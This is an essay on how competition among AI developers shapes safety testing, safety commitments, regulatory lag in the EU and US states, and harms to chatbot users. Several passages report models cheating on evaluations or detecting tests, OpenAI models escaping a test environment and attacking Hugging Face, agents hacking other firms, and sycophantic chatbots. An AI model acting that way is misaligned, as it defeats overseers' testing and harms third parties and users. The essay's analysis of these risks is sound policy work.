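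Automation does not fully explain the shorter testing periods. A person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the work, TechBriefly reports. Three weeks would be enough to find such capabilities only if testing had become much faster. OpenAI had also committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised material, to see how much they could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. Automation would not explain why the newer models went without this test. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

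Other developers were also careless in 2025, at least about publishing their test results. Google released the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, Meta's document for Llama 4 was vague, and xAI had published none for Grok 3 when Swan wrote. When a document is late, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing was short.

The testers who spoke to Axios in 2026 blamed several things besides the race to market. Larger tests use more computing power and have become very expensive. Developers often give several testers one shared connection to a model and limit how much they can use it, which reduces how much each tester can do in a day. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all to the fact that developers let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said.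 Testers in that position can hardly insist on more time. Competition may make a developer want to finish quickly, but it can set the timetable because it has no duty to admit testers.

More time alone would not make the tests reliable, either. Models increasingly cheat on evaluations or detect that they are being tested, and many score so highly on standard hacking tests that evaluators can no longer distinguish them by their scores. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, wants outside tests during training, because a model can do harm before its release. An evaluation just before launch, however long, would come too late to prevent such harm.

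### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

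These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying a careless competitor. They do much less to prevent a gradual decline, because a company that promises only to stay stricter than the weakest firm can keep loosening its rules for as long as the weakest firm does. The clause only gives permission, so it does not show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard, but it does show that OpenAI regarded a rival's conduct as a possible reason for lowering one.

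In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes this history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would be shut out of safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

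Anthropic's second reason, in a passage quoted by Firstpost, was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. If Congress had been about to bind every developer to the same limit, Anthropic would have had less to fear from keeping its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July. According to Mentat, a news digest that links to TIME's report, Anthropic would now pause only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk was material. Under that rule, a company in second place would have no obligation to stop, however dangerous its model was.

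This is the most direct evidence on promises, because the company itself connects the weaker commitment to its rivals. Mark Thomas goes further in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), writing that the competitive structure left Anthropic no choice and that OpenAI cut its testing time in response to the same problem. The first claim is too strong, because Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted slower growth. Mentat notes that it dropped the pledge during record fundraising, not in a crisis. A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that critics dislike. Thomas's second claim is an inference from the timing and the Financial Times' sources.

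A company that weakens a safety promise may still act as carefully as before. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, and credits it for admitting this openly rather than quietly breaking its promise. If Anthropic was already deciding case by case, the new policy may have changed little except what outsiders could hold it to. Within six weeks of dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its most capable model.

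### Warnings and fears inside the companies

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, described them in September 2026 in an article that Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees, whom the Times did not name, said the company added no security measures. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

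Because reporters read the emails, this is better evidence than recollection alone. But the reply, as reported, mentions a deadline and no competitor. OpenAI might have set that date to beat Google, to please investors or to keep a promise to customers. The link to rivalry came from an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security. He thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes his remark.

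Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now heads the AI Futures Project, put more of the blame on OpenAI itself. He pointed to poor security and careless training, but added that other developers were not much better, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete with one another, so if OpenAI has had more worrying incidents than the rest, as the Times reported, competition alone cannot explain the difference. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI research.

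Three people whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 also accused it of punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If the accusation is true, other employees have a reason to keep quiet, and the public would hear fewer warnings. The accusation would still not explain why OpenAI wanted silence.

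For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought training should stop altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the implications feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but executives had not yet made those decisions. Both companies were still withholding the models when Mills wrote, so the article can also serve as evidence of restraint.

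More than 1,200 other people at leading AI companies, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories are well placed to know how their employers think. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the petition's language, so the petition is not entirely independent evidence about OpenAI.

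### What outside experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons, and can revise their ratings over several rounds. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

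If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts rated the severity of this risk at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, tied for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, their average estimate fell to 7%.

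The fall for racing was one of the largest in the study. The experts may think racing is easier to control than environmental harm, for which the figure stayed above 10%. But a risk that starts high has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also did not specify the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

The study is weak evidence that competition shortens tests. Its definition of competitive dynamics already includes the link between racing and unsafe releases, so the experts were rating how bad the link would be, not whether it exists. They answered in late 2025, before Anthropic changed its policy and the pauses of 2026. Their ratings do show that people who study AI take the link seriously, but competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices when all the participants picked their three greatest concerns.

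### When developers held back

If competition left no room for caution, developers would not delay products or stop training. In 2026 they did both.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April, it let only a limited group use the preview, because the model could exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, although it could still use the model itself and learn from it. The company has grown so quickly that it is hard to tell from its total revenue how much it lost. Axios reports that the announcement led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. The government later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. Anthropic's rivals therefore had less chance to profit from its caution than rivals do in the race models.

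OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra, its strongest hacking model, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, and by 11 September so many people were using it that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The decision to release it may be sound if the safeguards are good, but OpenAI still took a faster route to market than Anthropic had chosen in April.

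Before that release, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs of how capable Astra was. In a later essay, OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Neither report quantifies that disadvantage.

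*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. If that applied to all its work and its supply of chips were fixed, the company would get about 17% less done (1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83). Unlike a pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does, so a rival that doesn't do such monitoring has a lasting advantage.

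OpenAI paused after an accident, so the pause is limited evidence of how cautious firms ordinarily are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm facing a high enough risk gains from a brief pause even if its rival never slows down. OpenAI fits that case, since its models had just attacked other companies and continuing unchanged could have been worse for its business than stopping. A shortage of computing power may also have given it a reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects the September freeze on subscriptions to the load from Astra. That load cannot have caused the August pause, which came first, but it may have made the wider slowdown Altman talked about in September less of a sacrifice.

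By the end of September OpenAI had said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网. It released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, about two months after GPT-6, so the cancellation did not hold up its next release for long. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share offering. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been preparing offerings at valuations above a trillion dollars. Postponing an offering delays access to a very large sum of money but does not by itself lengthen any safety test. It could help indirectly if managers without public shareholders to impress felt freer to miss a launch date.

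Rivals mostly responded with statements. Martin writes that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for slower progress at the frontier, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. AI stocks fell that week, suggesting that an actual slowdown might be costly. Anthropic went ahead with its own share offering in November, and Google kept releasing new models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for better security, but it did not present this as a response to OpenAI's pause.

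Some promises also became stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI called the fullest form of this documentation a goal, and it can change the guidelines itself. The employees it dismissed soon afterwards feared that it would retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies. Even so, the proposal is hard to explain if competition only ever weakens safety policies.

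### How strong the case is

The evidence that competition weakens safety is strongest for companies' promises. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause and named its competitors as a reason, and OpenAI published a clause under which a rival's conduct may justify weaker safeguards. Both companies put this in writing, though they might have other motives that they prefer not to mention.

METR's three weeks of testing on o3 and o4-mini are publicly documented. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for its reports that testing time had fallen from six months to less than a week and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with rivals. Emails seen by the New York Times show that executives put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring. The claim that rivals determined the date is an inference, though a reasonable one when customers switch developers so easily. Nobody has yet shown how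 much longer any developer would have tested without competitors, or which faults the extra weeks would have uncovered.

Competition has therefore very probably weakened what frontier developers promise, and has probably shortened some of their tests. But a developer can sometimes slow down alone, despite the common claim that none can. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models without waiting for anyone else, though only after its models had attacked other companies. None of its main rivals is known to have stopped with it.

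## Why rules arrive after the products they govern

When a developer cuts its tests short, an outside authority can limit the damage by catching what the tests would have found. To do so, it needs suitable rules in force when the product reaches users, and with AI it has seldom had them. This regulatory lag is older than AI, and the British scholar David Collingridge described it as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will be harmful. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's cases included lead in petrol, which oil companies and carmakers had come to depend on before governments acted against it. He doubted that better forecasting would help, and advised governments to prefer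 choices they could easily reverse.

Later writers call the wider pattern the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant attributed it to laws that stay fixed while products change, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. More staff and shorter procedures can speed up these institutions, but they cannot solve Collingridge's problem of predicting what a new product will do.

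Rules arrive late because several delays add up. Officials need time to learn what a product does and whom it harms. Legislators then have to agree on a rule, and an agency has to hire people who can apply it. Those people have to investigate before they can order a correction. Speeding up one step achieves little if the next one stalls.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no category for a model that could serve almost any purpose. CSIS writes that legislators "scrambled" to add one after ChatGPT's release. The table lists the Act's main steps alongside some of the models released between them. The dates from August 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's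 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Models released since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on its content | GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, Gemini 1 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3, GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | o1, o3, Gemini 2, Claude 4 |
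| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 5 |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent | GPT-6, Gemini 4 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released ten generations of models between the proposal and the start of enforcement, counting only whole version numbers. Five of the ten appeared after the EU published the final text in July 2024. The count is crude because companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. It leaves out o1, for example, the first model OpenAI released that reasons at length before it answers.

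The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, about 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators took about 12 of those months to agree on the content and eight more to complete the formalities. The other 24 were waiting periods that they wrote into the Act, one year before the duties began and another before the Commission could enforce them. More than half of the delay was therefore deliberate, giving companies time to prepare and the Commission time to build an office.

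The high-risk rules have taken longer, even though they were in the draft from the start. They were due to apply in August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, and a year later to AI inside regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original first date.

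The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time. The standards matter because the Act's duties are general. For example, a hiring tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a standard specifies which tests would show that it is. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. By March 2026, seven months after governments' own deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising AI, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

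The Commission had wanted the rules' new start dates to fall six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan and stop a slow standards committee from postponing the law indefinitely. But they also mean the same problem could return in 2027 if the standards are late again.

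The Omnibus also contains the EU's fastest piece of AI law-making. In January 2026, manipulated sexual images linked to Grok spread on X. In March, member states' governments added a ban on tools that make such images to the Omnibus, and Parliament proposed its own version. The ban became law in July and took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal. Legislators could see the harm, few people defended the tools, and a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament. Few dangers from frontier models meet all three conditions before an accident happens.

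### Three state laws

American states have moved faster than the EU, partly by requiring less. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have placed duties on developers, auditors, and companies that rent out computing power. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after the industry strongly opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

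SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It imposes similar duties but, in CSIS's comparison, has no whistleblower protection. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

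| Law | Legislature passed it | Governor signed it | In force | Passage to force | New generations in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Under 4 months | 1 (Gemini 3) |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 18 months | 5 so far (GPT-5, GPT-6, Gemini 3, Gemini 4, Claude 5) |
| Illinois SB 315 | By early June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | About 7 months | 3 so far (Claude 5, GPT-6, Gemini 4) |

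These laws can remain current when a new generation of models arrives because they regulate how a developer assesses risk, and the same duty applies to GPT-5 and GPT-6. Their thresholds will probably become outdated sooner. Legislators based them on the amount of computation used in training because it can be measured in advance, but developers may later find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less. The EU's threshold is lower, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, so it can correct for the threshold's gaps without a new law.

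### Federal law and pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Technology companies often favour it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described another Republican attempt that November.

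In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Such an order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it does not repeal state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can repeal them, and it has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

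Congress could override state AI laws, and two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would have done so in part. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate the use of AI. It would have displaced a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition among activists on both left and right, and the conservative congressman Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter".

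In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has narrower pre-emption and would set national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Obernolte said regulation should keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that.

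The state laws therefore still stand. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. A federal law would add to regulatory lag if it displaced state rules on the day it passed but gave developers 18 months before the federal duties began, because nothing would replace the displaced rules during that time.

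### Staff, money and the first cases

In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Recruitment was slow, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that the office had just over 125 staff and had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The office reached its planned size at about the time it gained the power to impose fines. It had 145 staff by July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

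Only 34 of the EU AI Office's 145 staff worked in regulation and compliance, and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is more than twice the present size of the two units combined. The Omnibus has also given the office more work by making it the sole supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the office to act on one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will, and OpenAI made two major releases in less time than that in the autumn of 2026.

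American overseers of AI started with little money. In fiscal 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to the federal AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in about $10 million every two hours. An overseer doesn't need to match a developer's spending, because it has no models to train, but it does need people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and developers compete for the same people.

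The size of the possible penalties is a smaller problem. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $1 billion on those nine months of Anthropic's revenue. But the office would first have to build a case that survives in court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

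The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It was slower to learn of the summer's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU heard about the attack from a company's blog post.

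By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. In late November the Commission was still questioning both companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

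Foreign pressure may also slow enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious retaliation. If the Commission expects retaliation, it has a reason to prefer dialogue to fines, even when its staff find violations.

### Does competition cause the lag?

If competition shortens the interval between releases, more products reach users before the rules arrive, even though the government is no slower than before.

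Competition does not necessarily cause the delay itself. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, while New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than 12 months after signature. The two laws cover much the same companies and impose much the same requirements. Competition between those companies cannot explain the difference, because both states faced the same market.

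Political choice explains more of the delay. Newsom's veto set California back by about a year. The White House considered a compulsory review after Anthropic announced Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. But the June order created a voluntary scheme. Within weeks, officials had identified the danger and had a remedy in mind, but they then settled for a weaker one. Democratic senators later called the result unpredictable and its standards opaque (Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

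Lobbying has affected both the content and the timing of rules. Bills in New York and California once required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, but legislators removed the requirement from both, in New York's case after fierce opposition. In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission in a July 2025 letter to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but proposed the Omnibus four months later. The letter may have contributed, but the standards were also missing, and companies would have had trouble complying without them.

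In Gan's model of racing, firms trapped in a race would gain from a common limit, so they should welcome one rather than lobby against it. Their opposition suggests that they do not feel trapped, that they doubt the rule would bind their foreign rivals, or that they simply dislike its cost, as a monopolist would too.

Scientists have not agreed on a test for whether a model is safe. Even if every politician wanted strict rules, a legislature could require developers to assess a model's risks but could not set a pass mark, as it can for car brakes. Competition makes this problem worse when it leaves testers less time with each model. But most of the delay comes from politics, missing standards and slow hiring, and all three would remain in a less competitive industry.

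### Existing law and the cost of haste

Many lawyers reply that counting new statutes overstates the gap. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued that a new technology calls for new law only when it creates a harm that no rule covers, when nobody can tell how an old rule applies, when an old rule covers too much or too little, or when the rule has lost its purpose. Otherwise the old law works, as when a company lies about its chatbot's accuracy and so breaks existing consumer law. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

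The Grok images are a good test of this reply. The Commission could investigate X under the Digital Services Act without waiting for any AI rule. But the act's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, and a small "nudification" app could do the same harm without being subject to them. The new ban covers such apps too.

Existing law is weakest against the largest harms, since no developer could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed thousands. Consumer agencies also need evidence, which the company often holds. The disclosure duties in the state laws help by producing documents that a regulator or an injured person can later use.

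Waiting can also lead to better rules. If the EU had enacted its 2021 draft of the AI Act within a year, the Act would have had no rules for the models behind ChatGPT. Even the version it passed in 2024 needed changes. The EU's amending regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", because the old wording risked treating harmless software as high-risk. It also softens a duty to train staff in the use of AI, which had burdened small companies in particular. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes California's shutdown requirement.

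Delaying a rule can also leave more products exempt after it takes effect. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a type of system that lawfully reaches the market before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. Legislators moved the deadline to December 2027, giving companies 16 more months to launch exempt products. A vendor whose hiring tool might not meet the requirements now has a reason to release it before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

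Collingridge's advice suggests regulating early with rules that can be corrected easily. A duty to publish test results is simple to amend or drop, while a ban on a whole class of models or a long moratorium on state laws does more damage if it proves mistaken.

### The argument about China

The most common political objection to stricter American rules is that they would let China take the lead. The argument has five premises:

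1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage.
2. China is close enough to overtake the United States if American developers slow down.
3. Oversight would slow them enough to matter.
4. China would not slow its own developers to match.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that oversight would prevent.

The Trump administration has built its policy on this reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes the policy's aim as winning the global AI race, particularly against China. Many Democrats accept at least the starting point. Senator Chris Coons said that American prosperity and safety depend on "our ability to win the AI race" when he introduced a resolution with the Republican Tom Cotton (*Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial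 intelligence dominance*, 2025).

An advantage may not last. A country could have the best model and still gain less than one that uses slightly weaker models in more factories, hospitals and armed forces. Chinese companies also publish many of their models' parameters, so others can benefit from their progress. A lasting advantage is more plausible if AI comes to do most of the research on its own successors, but a badly controlled system would then also be more dangerous.

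How much oversight slows developers depends on the kind of oversight. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but does not delay a release. A 30-day government review delays sales by up to a month, while the developer keeps training its next model. If the American lead were six months, neither measure would come close to erasing it. Binding limits on the growth of capabilities, as in the SAFE AI Act, could erase it if China set no similar limit. People who cite China against every form of regulation treat these measures as if they all caused the same delay.

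Some oversight would protect the lead. A rival that steals a model's parameters gains in a day what took the developer months of training, and nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared require developers to guard against such theft. The administration set aside its dislike of regulation when it cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, because it had concluded that an uncontrolled release could threaten national security more than a delay would.

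China began regulating its developers early. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and three years before the EU could enforce its own rules for such models. A company offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's output must respect "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, the developer tests the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

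DeepSeek and Moonshot AI became serious competitors while subject to China's pre-release reviews, which weakens the claim that any check before release would cripple an industry. The reviews are much weaker evidence that China would match an American slowdown. They deal mainly with political content, social order and ordinary consumer harms, and the 2023 measures exempt research and products not offered to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a more dangerous model without the review required for its public chatbot.

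The final premise requires comparing the dangers, which advocates on both sides usually fail to do. If the main danger is a Chinese military advantage, the United States has a reason to accept some risk of accidents. If the main danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, developing it first would not protect the United States, because an American model could do the damage as easily as a Chinese one. Neither danger justifies leaving a chatbot's medical advice unchecked, because making that advice accurate would not put any American laboratory behind a Chinese one.

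## How competition between chatbots affects their users

Competition helps users most with the qualities they can judge for themselves. Users can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is fast, cheap and pleasant, so a developer that falls behind on these loses customers. Competition does less to improve what few people can assess, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or how a year of talking to it affects a lonely teenager.

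Economists use the term hidden quality for features that buyers can't easily check. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished qualities a buyer can check before paying from those a buyer discovers only through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added qualities a buyer may be unable to judge even after use, such as whether a car needed the repair a mechanic carried out. Chatbot users see the price before they subscribe and learn the tone by chatting, but they may never find out whether the advice they got about a rash was right. A developer that spends money on making such advice more accurate can't easily charge more for it.

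### Two chatbots, one safer and one more engaging

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each sell a companion chatbot, one that acts as a friend or confidant, for $10 a month. Birch's chatbot flatters users and keeps them talking, and a typical user enjoys it slightly more than Alder's. It also seriously harms five in 1,000 users each month, compared with one in 1,000 for Alder's. If each case costs the injured person $2,000 on average, the harm averages $10 a month per Birch user and $2 per Alder user.

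| Dollars per user per month | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the conversations | 20 | 23 |
| Price | 10 | 10 |
| Gain the user can see | 10 | 13 |
| Average hidden harm | 2 | 10 |
| Gain after harm | 8 | 3 |

Users who see only the first three lines choose Birch and lose an average of $5 a month as a result. Among a million users, Birch's chatbot injures 4,000 more people a month than Alder's would. Alder can win its customers back by cutting its price by more than $3 or making its own chatbot flatter people too.

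Users would prefer Alder once they took into account more than $3 of the $8 difference in harm, so even partial information could improve their choice. Liability could also lead them to Alder. If each firm had to compensate the people it injured and raised its price to cover the cost, Alder would charge $12 and Birch $20, and Alder would be the better buy on visible terms alone.

Removing competition might make users worse off. With no rival, Alder could keep its safer design and charge $18, which would leave the average user with no net benefit after harm, compared with $3 from Birch. But the $3 is an average, and in any month five of every 1,000 Birch users bear all the harm.

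Users seem to like flattery that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel. People who got sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree too readily, became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

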